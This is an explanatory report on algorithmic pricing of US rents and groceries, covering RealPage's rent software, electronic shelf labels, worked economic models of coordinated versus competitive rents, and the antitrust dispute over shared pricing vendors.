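# Algorithmic pricing and the cost of food and housing

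## How rents and food prices are set, and what software changes

Algorithmic pricing means setting or recommending prices with software that follows rules or makes estimates from data. Airlines began pricing seats this way decades ago. Landlords, supermarkets and grocery delivery platforms now do it too, and people disagree about whether necessities cost more as a result. Critics fear that rival landlords who use the same program to set rents stop competing with each other, and that shops can use data on shoppers to charge each household the most it will pay. Defenders say the software only adjusts prices to demand, faster than a person could. Most of the research comes from the United States.

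American households spent an average of $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Housing took 33.9 percent of that and food 13.0 percent. Households spent $10,633 on food, with $6,491 going to groceries and $4,142 to restaurants and other meals out, so a one percent rise in grocery prices costs the average household about $65 a year. The average for rented dwellings, $6,272, is far below what tenants actually pay because it is spread over all households, including homeowners. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, put rent at about 30 percent of household spending on average.

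### Setting a rent and pricing a shelf

Owners of large American apartment buildings often hire management companies, whose staff set the rents. Jeffrey Roper, who helped develop the pricing program YieldStar, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that in the early 2000s managers were still pricing "on a paper napkin". Leasing agents phoned nearby buildings to ask what they charged, checked how many of their own apartments were empty, and cut the rent if there were too many. They cut rents because an empty apartment earns nothing, while the mortgage and staff cost the same.

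Revenue management software recommends a rent for each apartment and updates it daily. The dominant American supplier is RealPage, a Texas company that sells YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). In December 2017 it also bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO). YieldStar uses the building's own leases and vacancies, the number and size of apartments about to come free, and rents in nearby buildings. RealPage collects many of those rents from its other clients, so the program has the rents tenants actually pay, whereas a phone call to another building yields only the advertised rent. LRO's developer told ProPublica that he built LRO to run on public market data instead. YieldStar then forecasts demand, estimates how strongly renters react to a higher rent, and recommends a price for each type of apartment and length of lease.

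The manager then sees a screen with two choices, "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". Managers can refuse a recommendation, and they can tell the program how full they want the building to be. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that managers adopt as many as 90 percent of the recommendations.

A supermarket has far more prices to set than a landlord. A Walmart store carries more than 120,000 items and makes thousands of price changes a week, according to Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026). Without software, a chain's buyers start with the supplier's price, add a percentage that varies by type of product, check what rivals charge, and discount some items for a week or two. Workers then replace the paper tags by hand, a job that Walmart says used to take several workers days.

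Pricing software for shops uses past sales, competitors' prices and other information to predict how much of a product will sell, and at what profit, at each of several prices (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, Associated Press). Some programs only recommend a price, while others set it automatically.

Electronic shelf labels are digital price tags that a store can change from a central computer. They display prices but don't calculate them. They remove most of the labour of changing prices, which used to be a good reason for stores to leave them alone. *Priced Out, Pushed Out* (Glottmann and Cosby, 2026), a paper from the American union federation AFL-CIO, warns that stores with these labels could change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day, using the same software that online retailers use. Walmart says its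 staff approve every change and usually send it out when few people are shopping. The two accounts are compatible, because the union is describing what the equipment permits and Walmart is describing how it currently uses it.

The programs also differ in how they set prices. The simplest follow a fixed rule, such as "match the cheapest rival nearby, but never sell below cost". Economists call many programs of this kind repricers. A forecasting program, such as YieldStar, uses past data to estimate demand and then computes the price that should earn the most if the estimate is right. A learning system can work without an estimate of demand. It tries a price, records the profit, tries another, and moves towards the prices that earned the most. Researchers have studied learning systems mostly in simulated markets, and Calder-Wang and Kim call the evidence from real markets sparse.

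In the rental and grocery businesses, "AI" usually means forecasting, often with machine-learning methods that find patterns in larger and messier data than older statistical methods could handle. The label alone doesn't show how a program works. RealPage introduced AI Revenue Management in 2020, and when the US Justice Department later sued the company, it said the product used code similar to YieldStar's. Nobody outside RealPage knows exactly how either program calculates a rent.

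### What a seller can charge

Whatever the method, most of these programs are after one quantity. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If a shop raises the price of eggs by one percent and sells four percent fewer cartons, the elasticity is −4. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and the markup is the amount by which the price exceeds it. For a seller after the largest possible profit, the best price satisfies a short formula:

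(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / |elasticity|

The formula follows from a balance. Suppose another carton of eggs costs the shop $3 and it charges $4. Raising the price by one percent brings in four cents more on each carton it still sells, or about $4 on a hundred cartons. With an elasticity of −4 it also loses four sales, each of which earned $1, so the gain and the loss cancel and $4 is the best price. The formula agrees: the markup is a quarter of the price, and 1/4 is one over the elasticity. (In calculus, profit is (p − c) × q(p), where p is the price, c the marginal cost and q the quantity sold. Setting its derivative to zero gives the same result.)

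If the shop's customers have no car and the next supermarket is an hour away by bus, a one percent price rise might reduce sales by only two percent. The elasticity is then −2, so the markup should be half the price, and the most profitable price for the same eggs at the same cost is $6. If the elasticity lies between 0 and −1, the formula has no solution because every price increase adds to profit. A profit-maximizing seller would keep raising the price until customers started to react more strongly.

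Competition keeps markups on food and housing from being enormous, even though both are necessities. People can't stop eating, but they can buy their eggs elsewhere, so a single supermarket faces a much larger elasticity of demand than all supermarkets together. Likewise, one apartment building faces a much larger elasticity than all the buildings in a neighbourhood. A program that computes the best rent for one landlord could use the same data and formula as one that computes it for a group of landlords and still return a different number, because tenants find it harder to avoid the whole group. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that outsiders can't tell which of the two elasticities RealPage's calculation uses, and much of the dispute over rent software is about this question.

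One more tenant in an existing building costs the landlord little beyond repairs and cleaning. But an apartment let cheaply today can't be let next month to someone who would pay more. Revenue management treats that lost chance as a cost, so the software may recommend leaving an apartment empty for a while. ProPublica reports that Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, told investors in 2017 about a landlord with more than 40,000 apartments that had aimed to keep 97 or 98 percent of them full. Using YieldStar, it ran at 95 percent and took in 3 to 4 percent more revenue. Those figures imply that rent per occupied apartment rose by roughly 6 percent. Winn was promoting a product, and rents were climbing across the country, so the case illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how much the software added.

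Supermarkets often respond to talk of markups by pointing to their thin profits. Food retailers kept 2.1 percent of sales as profit in 2025, according to *The Food Retailing Industry Speaks 2026* (2026), an annual survey by FMI, the industry's trade association. But a shop can have sizeable markups and still earn little, because profit is what remains after wages, buildings and all other costs, while the markup in the formula is measured against the cost of one more carton. Thin profits also strengthen the incentive to price well. If a chain with a 2.1 percent margin raised its average price by one percent, and its sales volume and costs stayed the same, its profit would grow by nearly half.

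Demand-based pricing and personalised pricing are often reported together, but they use elasticity differently. Demand-based pricing changes a price as demand, stock or occupancy changes. For example, a landlord might ask more for two-bedroom apartments when only a few are left, and less in winter, when fewer people move. This is also called dynamic pricing, or surge pricing when the price jumps at busy times. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, shows customers different prices based on data about them. An online grocer might offer $10 off to a shopper whose order history suggests she has begun buying elsewhere, and nothing to a regular who would have ordered anyway. The grocer is in effect estimating a separate elasticity for each shopper.

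In a price test, a seller shows customers different prices at random to learn how they respond. The delivery company Instacart did this with groceries before ending the practice. Sellers run these tests because ordinary sales records can mislead. A manager who raises rents every summer, when more people are moving, will see that buildings were full when rents were high, and could conclude that tenants don't mind paying more. Setting prices at random removes the link between high prices and busy seasons.

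### Prices that vary and prices that are higher

Prices can vary over time, vary between customers, or rise on average. People tend to object to all three together, but only a higher average raises the total that households pay.

A shop that sells 1,000 loaves a week at $4 takes in $4,000. If it switches to $3.80 on weekdays and $4.20 at weekends and sells 500 loaves in each part of the week, it still takes in $4,000, but weekend shoppers pay more and weekday shoppers less. If people keep to their habits and buy 600 of the loaves at the weekend, the shop takes in $4,040, one percent more. A simple average of the posted prices can miss this increase, so the average should be weighted by the number of loaves sold at each price.

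Suppose instead that the shop charges half its customers $4.40 and the other half $3.60. The total is again $4,000 if both halves buy the same amount, but $200 of the bill has moved from one group to the other. Who pays more depends on elasticity, which is different from income. A rich household with a car and time to compare prices may get the discount while a poor one with only one shop in reach does not.

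Finally, suppose the shop charges everybody $4.10 every day of the week. The bill goes up by $100, the largest increase of the three, even though the price never varies. An investigator who compared prices between shoppers or between hours of the day would find nothing wrong. Evidence that prices vary can be just as misleading. Durbin and D'Innocenzio cite a web data company, Decodo, which found that about half the American price changes it recorded in 2025, on products from electronics to clothing, were decreases. That count doesn't show whether prices ended up higher or lower, since the decreases may have been smaller than the increases.

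### How widely sellers use the software

Rent software has spread furthest among large landlords. By one report, software already recommended rents for about 15 percent of American apartments in 2011. RealPage disclosed in 2024 that 6.7 percent of rental homes in US metropolitan areas used its YieldStar or AIRM software and 3.7 percent used its LRO software. Applying those shares to about 40.5 million rental homes, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 4.2 million apartments used the software as of 2023. That is a tenth of all rentals, but about 21 percent of those in buildings with five or more apartments and about 30 percent of those in buildings with twenty or more. The estimate relies on RealPage's own disclosure and predates the company's November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department.

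National shares can differ from what a tenant finds in one neighbourhood. By 2019, all twenty of the largest management companies in Calder-Wang and Kim's data had adopted pricing software. ProPublica found in 2022 that in one Seattle ZIP code, ten companies managed 70 percent of the market-rate apartments in buildings with five or more units, and all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.

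Electronic shelf labels are spreading much faster. Walmart had them in about 2,300 American stores in March 2026 and expected to have them in every store within a year. Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart to Expand Digital Shelf Labels Chainwide* (2026) puts the chain's total at more than 4,600 stores. Kroger, a large supermarket chain, began testing labels in 2018, had them in roughly 500 stores by 2023, and now uses them in almost all of its 21 retail divisions, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports. New Jersey has banned new labels for one year while the state studies them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Having the labels does not mean a store changes prices often. A manager at Relex Solutions, which sells software to retailers, told Durbin and D'Innocenzio that stores typically update the labels on a regular schedule, often weekly.

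An electronic shelf label makes it easy to change a price over time but difficult to charge customers different prices, because everyone standing in front of it sees the same one. Online, each shopper looks at a separate screen, so prices can easily differ between customers. That makes the growth of online grocery shopping at least as important as the labels. Its share of American grocery spending rose from under 15 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to over 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to a shopper survey reported in Chain Store Age's *Online grocery sales sustain strong growth rate in Q1 2026* (2026). Silverstein's *Grocery e-commerce and in-store sales head in opposite directions* (2026), using figures from the market researcher Circana, reported that online sales of food and drink rose by more than 15 percent in the four weeks to October 4, 2026, while sales in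 physical stores fell by almost 3 percent.

FMI's *Digital Engagement Is Transforming Grocery Shopping* (2026) includes a projection that online sales will reach $452 billion by 2028, or 25.5 percent of the market. This implies a total market of nearly $1.8 trillion. Americans spent $1.096 trillion on food for the home in 2025, according to Pro Farmer's *Consumer spending on food hits an all-time high in 2025*, so the projection must include much besides food, and the online share of food alone may differ.

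## The view that shared pricing software weakens competition

Landlords compete largely by undercutting each other. A landlord with too many empty apartments lowers the rent or offers a free month, tenants move there, and nearby landlords have to respond. Critics of rent software think this stops happening when most landlords in a neighbourhood use rents recommended by the same company, even if the landlords never meet.

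The Justice Department and eight state attorneys general sued RealPage on these grounds in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and lease terms, which RealPage used to train and run software that recommended rents to those same landlords. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that training a machine to break the law is itself illegal.

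The complaint relies heavily on statements by people at RealPage. In company documents, RealPage described its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and as a way to avoid "the race to the bottom in down markets". One executive saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that keeps the whole industry down. Another told a landlord that competitor data might turn a $10 increase for the day into a $50 one. One landlord liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". The department also alleged that RealPage trained landlords to offer fewer free months and employed pricing advisors who monitored whether landlords complied.

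The Justice Department picked these remarks because they help its case, and salespeople exaggerate. The remarks are good evidence that RealPage wanted landlords to worry less about being undercut, but weaker evidence that the software achieved this. The department settled with the company without a verdict on whether it did.

Renters who sued RealPage in October 2022 alleged that landlords agreed to use the rents RealPage recommended and also to stagger their lease renewal dates through RealPage, so that fewer apartments would come free at the same time. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024), by the economist Joseph Harrington, quotes their complaint. Staggering could weaken competition even if every recommended rent were fair, because a landlord with few empty apartments has little reason to cut the rent.

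Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, uses the term "algorithmic cartel manager" for a shared program that collects information from each competitor and sets the pricing rules for all of them. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, wants RealPage's product shut down. Its *DOJ Complaint Reveals Startling New Details about RealPage's Alleged Collusion* (2024) accuses the company of using staff to "force" recommendations on landlords, a stronger charge than the Justice Department's claim that advisors monitored compliance.

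### Two buildings and one program

Some arithmetic makes the claim easier to judge. Take two imaginary buildings in the same neighbourhood, each with 100 apartments. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real market. With rents in hundreds of dollars, the number of apartments each building lets is

q = 240 − 10 × own rent + rival's rent

If one building raises its rent by $100, it loses ten tenants. One moves to the other building, and nine leave the neighbourhood or stop renting. Each additional tenant costs the landlord $800 a month (8 in the formula), which covers repairs and the lost chance of letting the apartment to somebody else later.

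Suppose first that each landlord prices separately. The profit of each is

(own rent − 8) × (240 − 10 × own rent + rival's rent)

Setting the derivative with respect to own rent to zero gives 320 − 20 × own rent + rival's rent = 0. The buildings are identical, so the two rents are equal and the condition becomes 19 × rent = 320. Each landlord charges about $1,684, lets 88.4 apartments and earns about $78,180 a month.

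Now suppose one program sets both rents to maximize the landlords' joint profit. When both rents rise by $100, each building loses only nine tenants, because the tenant who would have crossed the street has no cheaper building to go to. In hundreds of dollars, profit per building is (rent − 8) × (240 − 9 × rent), which is highest when 18 × rent = 312. Each building charges about $1,733, lets 84 apartments and earns $78,400.

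In this example, coordination raises rents by $49, or 2.9 percent, and leaves about four more apartments empty in each building. The 84 remaining tenants together pay roughly $4,100 more a month. The landlord keeps only about $217 of that, because the empty apartments cost nearly as much as the higher rents bring in. Coordination therefore harms tenants far more than it helps landlords.

Economists call the $1,733 outcome coordinated pricing, meaning that rents are at the level that maximizes joint profit, whether or not anyone agreed to set them there. Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" in this sense and say that they don't detect any act of agreement.

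Real neighbourhoods have more than two landlords, and not all of them use the same software. Harrington's 2024 model covers this case with the same kind of demand, except that "rival's rent" becomes the average rent of all the other buildings. Let s be the share of landlords on the system. When subscribers raise their rents together by $100, the average rent around each of them rises by s × $100, so each loses 10 − s tenants. If the system maximizes the subscribers' joint profit and everyone else prices alone, the rents satisfy two equations:

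subscribers' rent = (240 + 8 × (10 − s) + (1 − s) × others' rent) / (2 × (10 − s))

others' rent = (320 + s × subscribers' rent) / (19 + s)

The table gives their solutions for several values of s. The last two columns are for buildings that are closer substitutes, with demand of 240 − 12 × own rent + 3 × rivals' average rent. In this case, a landlord who raises the rent by $100 loses twelve tenants, three of them to rivals, and the neighbourhood as a whole still loses nine.

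| Share of landlords on the system | Subscribers' rent | Others' rent | Subscribers' rent, closer substitutes | Others' rent, closer substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,684 | – | $1,600 |
| 25% | $1,696 | $1,684 | $1,627 | $1,601 |
| 50% | $1,707 | $1,685 | $1,657 | $1,604 |
| 75% | $1,720 | $1,686 | $1,693 | $1,609 |
| All | $1,733 | – | $1,733 | – |

Rents rise with the share of landlords who subscribe because fewer remain outside to undercut them. Coordination also raises rents more when buildings are close substitutes, because there was more competition to lose. If tenants switch easily between buildings, competition between separate landlords lowers the rent to $1,600, but the coordinated rent is still $1,733 because the neighbourhood as a whole faces the same demand. Easier switching therefore widens the gap from $49 to $133.

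Landlords who don't use the software also charge slightly more, because their competitors' rents have risen. Comparing subscribers' rents with those of neighbouring landlords who don't subscribe would therefore understate the software's effect.

### Coordination that nobody intended

A vendor could arrive at the $1,733 rent by mistake. Suppose both buildings have followed the same program for years, so their rents have always moved together. The vendor's analysts use the records to estimate how lettings respond to rent, and find that each building lost nine tenants whenever the rent went up by $100. This correctly describes the past, but it measures what happens when rents rise across the whole neighbourhood. If the program then uses this estimate to find the best rent for each building separately, it maximizes (rent − 8) × (240 − 9 × rent), with rent in hundreds of dollars, and gets the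 coordinated rent.

To find the right number, ten, the vendor would need periods when one building's rent changed and the other's did not. It could create them with a price test that varied each building's rent independently. If the test applied the same random change to both buildings, the vendor would get nine again.

A program can make a similar mistake by ignoring how rivals react. Suppose the first building raises its rent, and the second, whose program tracks nearby rents, raises its own by 60 cents for every dollar. The first building then loses 9.4 tenants per $100 increase. If both programs assume a building would lose 9.4 tenants per $100 even if its rival's rent stayed the same, the two rents settle at about $1,713, more than halfway to the coordinated level. Programs from different vendors could make this mistake too.

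Landlords would have little reason to complain, since their profits would be slightly higher than under competition. But an analyst who looked for either mistake could correct it, so the arithmetic shows only that harm can occur without a conspiracy. Calder-Wang and Kim say they can't explain how coordination would arise inside the algorithms they studied.

### Why a vendor might recommend competitive rents

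Competition authorities worried about shared pricing software years before the RealPage lawsuits. In 2018, the German Monopolies Commission suggested that a vendor might see collusive prices as a way to attract customers to its algorithm. Harrington first disputed this in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022) and has since extended his argument. He discloses that a defendant hired him in a lawsuit over hotels' use of a data analytics company, though nobody connected with the case funded or reviewed the research.

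His argument starts from the vendor's income, which comes from subscriptions. A landlord will pay no more for a subscription than the extra profit the software brings. High recommended rents raise a landlord's profit with or without the software, but they raise it more without.

In the example above, if all the subscribers charge $1,733 instead of $1,684, each earns about $217 more a month. A landlord who doesn't subscribe can then charge $1,687, let almost 89 apartments, and earn about $435 more a month than if everyone had charged $1,684. So the higher rents reduce what a landlord will pay for the software by about $218 a month. A vendor that wants the largest possible fee does better by keeping its average recommended rent at $1,684.

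The vendor instead sells a better response to changes in demand. Suppose that the 240 in the formula is 260 half the time and 220 the other half, and that only the vendor can tell which. A landlord without the software charges $1,684 in both cases. In Harrington's model, if every landlord subscribes, the software recommends about $1,795 when demand is strong and $1,573 when it is weak. A subscription is then worth about $1,110 a month to each building.

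Harrington compares these rents with what landlords would charge if each could forecast demand with its own program, which would be $1,789 in strong markets and $1,579 in weak ones. The shared vendor raises rents by about $6 in strong markets and lowers them by $6 in weak ones, leaving the average unchanged, because it takes into account that all its subscribers' rents change together.

Tenants still lose a little, because more of them are renting when rents are high. Harrington's 2022 article finds that outsourced pricing lowers consumer welfare and raises industry profit for this reason, and that the effect is larger when products are closer substitutes. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, add that a program that uses data on rivals' demand makes sellers' prices more correlated, especially if one vendor designs it for all of them. A tenant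 who finds one building expensive this week would then be more likely to find the next one expensive too.

In these models, landlords who subscribe have to charge whatever the program recommends. Real managers can refuse, and they would sometimes want to. Given what other landlords charge, the recommended rent is above a landlord's most profitable rent when demand is strong and below it when demand is weak. In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025), landlords can override the program, and the vendor can cut off anyone who does. The threat of losing the software leads landlords to follow its recommendations, and the average rent is again at the competitive level.

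Harrington's model also leads to a test. If landlords adopted the software under an agreement, subscribers' average rents should rise with the share of landlords who subscribe, as in the table, and should be higher than other landlords' rents. If each landlord decided independently, neither should happen. Calder-Wang and Kim also look at occupancy. If the software only helps landlords respond to demand, rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as more landlords subscribe, whereas coordination should raise rents and empty some apartments. But they warn that this pattern alone wouldn't prove coordination, because higher costs in areas with many subscribers could also produce it.

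### When that argument fails

Harrington's result assumes that a landlord can leave the system and undercut the others. It no longer holds if landlords commit together, so that either all of them join or none do. Then no landlord can stay out and profit from the others' high rents, and the vendor does best by maximizing joint profit.

Landlords wouldn't need to meet for this to happen. Harrington points out that a vendor could refuse to supply its software until enough rivals had signed up, or lower each customer's fee as more joined. He thinks the first arrangement would almost certainly attract antitrust attention, while the fee schedule could be less blatant.

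A pricing vendor is also unusually good at running a cartel. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, compares it with a manufacturer that coordinates the shops selling its goods. A manufacturer can suggest one retail price and check now and then whether shops charge it. A pricing vendor can adjust its recommendations to demand, routinely receives its customers' actual prices, and can withdraw the software from anyone who cheats. In a model by Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky, which Harrington and Ortner compare with their own, a colluding vendor hides some information from its customers by recommending the same price across a range of strong markets, so that they can't tell when undercutting would be most profitable.

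Good forecasting makes such a cartel more stable. A landlord who leaves the system in the example gains $218 a month by undercutting the $1,733 rent, but gives up forecasts worth about $1,110. If the vendor's fee is below about $893, the landlord is better off staying. Harrington concludes that a more useful product allows a higher markup. If he is right, RealPage can't rebut the charge of coordination just by showing that its software forecasts demand well.

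Harrington writes in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025) that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without the firms' support or knowledge. He therefore doesn't present his own model as a general guarantee against this.

The model also makes the strong assumption that landlords know the algorithm, or have learned over time what it does for them, and leave if they could earn more elsewhere. In practice vendors keep their algorithms secret, as Harrington and Ortner acknowledge. In the example, the $218 that a landlord could gain by undercutting is less than 0.3 percent of the building's monthly profit. A manager is unlikely to notice an amount that small among ordinary changes in vacancies and repairs. If landlords don't notice it, they won't leave, and the vendor has no reason to fear losing customers by recommending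 high rents.

Harrington and Ortner assume many landlords, each too small to affect the recommendations that others receive. If a company that manages a third of a neighbourhood stopped using the program and cut its rents, the program might lower the rents it recommended to everybody else, and the company would gain less from leaving. A landlord also needs empty apartments to win tenants by undercutting its rivals.

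In Harrington and Ortner's model, the vendor gets every landlord to follow every recommendation, but real landlords do not always follow them. According to the Justice Department's amended complaint of January 2025, which they quote, 40 to 50 percent of new leases between 2017 and mid-2023 were priced within 1 percent of RealPage's recommendation, nearly 60 percent within 2.5 percent, and more than 85 percent within 5 percent. ProPublica reported that former employees put the acceptance rate as high as 90 percent, which fits these figures only if acceptance is defined loosely.

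A loose definition of following the software can't settle the matter, because the competitive rent in the example, $1,684, is within 3 percent of the coordinated one. A manager who received a recommendation of $1,733 and charged the competitive rent instead would still count as having followed the software to within 5 percent. But a recommended rent can influence a manager who doesn't adopt it exactly, and Harrington and Ortner say economists still need a theory of how.

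Harrington also rejects an argument that renters made in a case against Yardi, a smaller rival of RealPage. They claimed that landlords would hand over confidential data only if they were sure their competitors would do the same. Harrington replies that a landlord gets better pricing from sharing its data even if no rival subscribes, and that a recommended rent doesn't reveal rivals' data. He seems right, but this doesn't help the vendor much, since the two-building example needs no confidential data. Rents in that example rise because the program maximizes joint profit or uses the wrong estimate of how tenants respond, and it could do either with advertised rents. A ban on pooling private data might therefore leave the problem in place.

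Nearly all of this theory deals with a single vendor. This is close to the situation for American apartments. In 2023 a RealPage representative told a property owner that the company had 80 to 85 percent of the market and its nearest competitor around 12 percent. Harrington and Ortner leave open what would happen if several vendors competed. They think a vendor with more subscribers would have better data and so attract still more, which could let one company dominate again. *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* argues more pessimistically that sellers' prices can align even when they use several vendors and the market looks competitive.

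## The view that software only makes prices follow demand

RealPage denies that its software weakens competition. It says the program does what a good manager does anyway, raising the rent when apartments let quickly and lowering it when they don't. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022), the company answers "Yes, of course" to the question of whether the software ever recommends lower rents. If two-bedroom apartments in a building are letting slowly, the program recommends a cut. RealPage argues that optimizing revenue is different from maximizing rents, because asking too much leaves apartments empty.

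RealPage also says that its program first looks at a building's own leases and vacancies to decide whether to raise, lower or keep a rent. It then uses aggregated rents from other buildings to estimate how strongly renters react to price, and so how large the change should be. By this account, the software carries less risk of collusion than the old practice of phoning rival buildings.

Economists call prices responsive when they follow changes in demand faster than a human manager would move them. Landlords say tenants benefit from this when the market weakens. AOBA, a landlord association in the Washington area, told a Maryland county council in its *Testimony on Council Bill 8-26, Landlord-Tenant Relations* (2026) that the tools let landlords lower rents sooner when supply grows or demand falls. Critics of RealPage concede some of this. Calder-Wang and Kim find that landlords who use the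 software charge less in downturns and more in recoveries. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a Biden White House analysis, grants that algorithms may make rents more responsive and tries to measure only the harm from coordination.

Jeffrey Roper, the YieldStar developer, goes further in a reply to ProPublica that he wrote with Donald Davidoff, another pioneer of rent software, and the consultant Dom Beveridge. The Real Deal's *Experts call claims of RealPage landlord cartel “bogus”* summarizes their argument that a landlord cartel isn't possible because owners want different things. The owner of a new building needs tenants quickly and will cut rents to get them, while the owner of a renovated one may wait for tenants who pay more. Neighbouring buildings also have different numbers of apartments about to come free.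 This is a good reason to expect the software to recommend different rents for different buildings, but it could still set all of them a few percent too high.

### Two buildings in a slump and a boom

The two buildings from the coordination example illustrate the effect of responsive rents when landlords compete. Each has 100 apartments and lets A − 10 × own rent + rival's rent, with rents in hundreds of dollars and a marginal cost of 8. A was 240 in the earlier example, but here it is 230 in a slump and 250 in a boom, each lasting half the time. Each landlord's best rent satisfies A + 80 − 20 × own rent + rival's rent = 0, and since the buildings are identical, both charge (A + 80) / 19. The table compares landlords who follow demand with landlords who charge $1,684 throughout.

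| | Unchanging rent | Apartments let per building | Responsive rent | Apartments let per building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | $1,684 | 78.4 | $1,632 | 83.2 |
| Boom | $1,684 | 98.4 | $1,737 | 93.7 |
| Average | $1,684 | 88.4 | $1,684 | 88.4 |

In the slump, tenants pay over $50 a month less with responsive rents than with unchanging ones, and each building houses almost five more of them. When managers leave the rent unchanged, tenants are slightly worse off than they would be under a cartel, because a program that maximized the two landlords' joint profit would charge only $1,678 in the slump.

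In the boom, rents are over $50 higher and each building lets almost five fewer apartments. This reverses the gain, so over the whole cycle exactly as many apartments stand empty as before. As in Harrington's model, tenants pay slightly more on average, about $3 a month in this case.

The claim that software leaves fewer apartments empty holds only when demand swings more widely. Suppose A moves between 225 and 255. At an unchanging rent of $1,684, 103 tenants want the 100 apartments in the boom and only 73 want them in the slump, so the building fills 87 on average. With responsive rents, it fills 96 in the boom and 81 in the slump, or 88 on average. The software helps here because the unchanging rent attracts three more tenants in the boom than the building can house, and their demand doesn't fill apartments in the slump.

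RealPage (2024) says that buildings with its software consistently have lower vacancy than the national average. That comparison can't show that the software caused the difference, since owners who buy it may have better buildings in better locations. In an earlier document, RealPage notes that vacancy fell over a decade in which use of the software grew, but a worsening housing shortage would also have reduced vacancy.

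### When the average rent goes up

The average in the table stays at $1,684 because booms and slumps are equally long and equally strong. If booms last twice as long as slumps, responsive rents average about $1,702. A manager who foresaw the longer booms would have charged $1,702 throughout, so software raises the average only if managers lag behind the market. In a growing city they may lag for years. If A rises by 10 every year and managers take a year to catch up, their tenants always pay over $50 a month less than the best rent. Software ends that discount, and while the city keeps growing there is no slump in which software would lower rents.

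In early 2026, the median American rent for new leases was 1.5 percent lower than a year earlier but still roughly 20 percent above its level before the pandemic, according to Axios' *Where rents are falling (or rising) most* (2026). General inflation and higher costs account for some of that increase, so it doesn't measure the effect of software, but it shows that tenants can't count on a downturn to reverse an earlier rise in rents.

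A second problem with this view is that software can raise rents at every stage of the business cycle. Many managers used to keep rents low on purpose, because full buildings are easier to run and empty apartments look like failure. Suppose both landlords in the example charge $1,600, which fills 96 of 100 apartments in normal times. A program that finds each landlord's best rent will raise this to $1,684 and leave about 88 rented. Even in a slump, it will charge $1,632, more than tenants used to pay. The landlords haven't colluded and still compete, but rents have gone up by about 5 percent.

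RealPage's own people have described something similar. ProPublica reported that a company executive said few property managers would raise rents by double digits by hand. Steve Winn's example of the landlord who gave up on 97 percent occupancy and earned more also fits. Defenders can reply that a cheap apartment benefits whoever already has it, while someone else gets turned away when the building is full. That is true in a boom, but in normal times the cheaper buildings house seven or eight more tenants each, and all of them pay less.

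RealPage's *Make The Most Of Your Inventory with AI Revenue Management* advertises that clients outperform the market by 2 to 4 percent "across all market cycles". It doesn't show how much of the extra revenue comes from higher rents and how much from more tenants. In a slump, a landlord can outperform the market by cutting rents early and taking tenants from slower rivals, so the claim is compatible with lower rents.

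The benefits also depend on managers following the program. In 2022 RealPage said clients commonly followed its recommendations 80 to 95 percent of the time. Britschgi's *RealPage Conspiracy Theories* reports that by June 2024, facing lawsuits, the company said clients accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases. The low figure makes price-fixing harder to believe, but it also means that managers ignored much of the advice that was supposed to bring rents down quickly. AOBA's testimony says RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department requires the company to remove or redesign features that could limit rent decreases. If the software had such features, it did not follow falling demand as closely as rising demand.

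Even a balanced cycle would leave some tenants worse off, because few people choose when to move. A tenant who signs a one-year lease in the boom pays about $630 more than under the unchanging rent, and somebody else gets the saving in the slump. Falling rents help tenants who lose their jobs in a recession, but booms don't always raise the pay of people already living in a city. In Austin, Texas, rents surged in 2021 and 2022 as people with remote jobs arrived, according to KEDT's *Austin rents dropped over 7% since last year* (2026), and residents with local wages had to pay the higher rents too.

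After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, displaced households needed apartments immediately, and RealPage says that many landlords chose to cap their rents. The company presents this as an example of human judgment working together with its software, but it also implicitly admits that software that followed demand would have set higher rents for those households.

### The housing shortage

Many defenders of pricing software think the argument over it misses the main cause of high rents, a shortage of homes in American cities. In *Introducing NMHC President Sharon Wilson Géno's New Blog Series*, Géno, who heads the National Multifamily Housing Council, a landlords' trade group, cites industry-commissioned research that the country needs 4.3 million more apartments between 2022 and 2035. R Street, a free-market think tank, doubts in *The Arguments Against RealPage Aren’t Real* that RealPage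 raised rents, and says supply and demand would have "dwarfed" any effect it had. The Council of Economic Advisers, on the other side of the dispute, also calls the shortage the root cause of high housing costs.

*Every Causal Claim is a Counterfactual* (Resnikoff, 2026) tests the rival explanation by generously assuming that RealPage's software made every rent in Washington, D.C., 7 percent higher. That figure is the top of the 2 to 7 percent range of revenue gains that RealPage advertised, according to a complaint by the city's attorney general. The median rent there rose 59 percent between 2001 and 2018, so without the software it would still have risen about 49 percent, and the housing crisis would be nearly as large.

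The calculation is sound and rebuts the claim that software is the main cause of the crisis, but it doesn't show that the software is harmless. Seven percent of a year's rent is most of a month's rent, and a tenant would notice losing that much. A shortage may also make coordination easier, since landlords with full buildings have no reason to undercut competitors.

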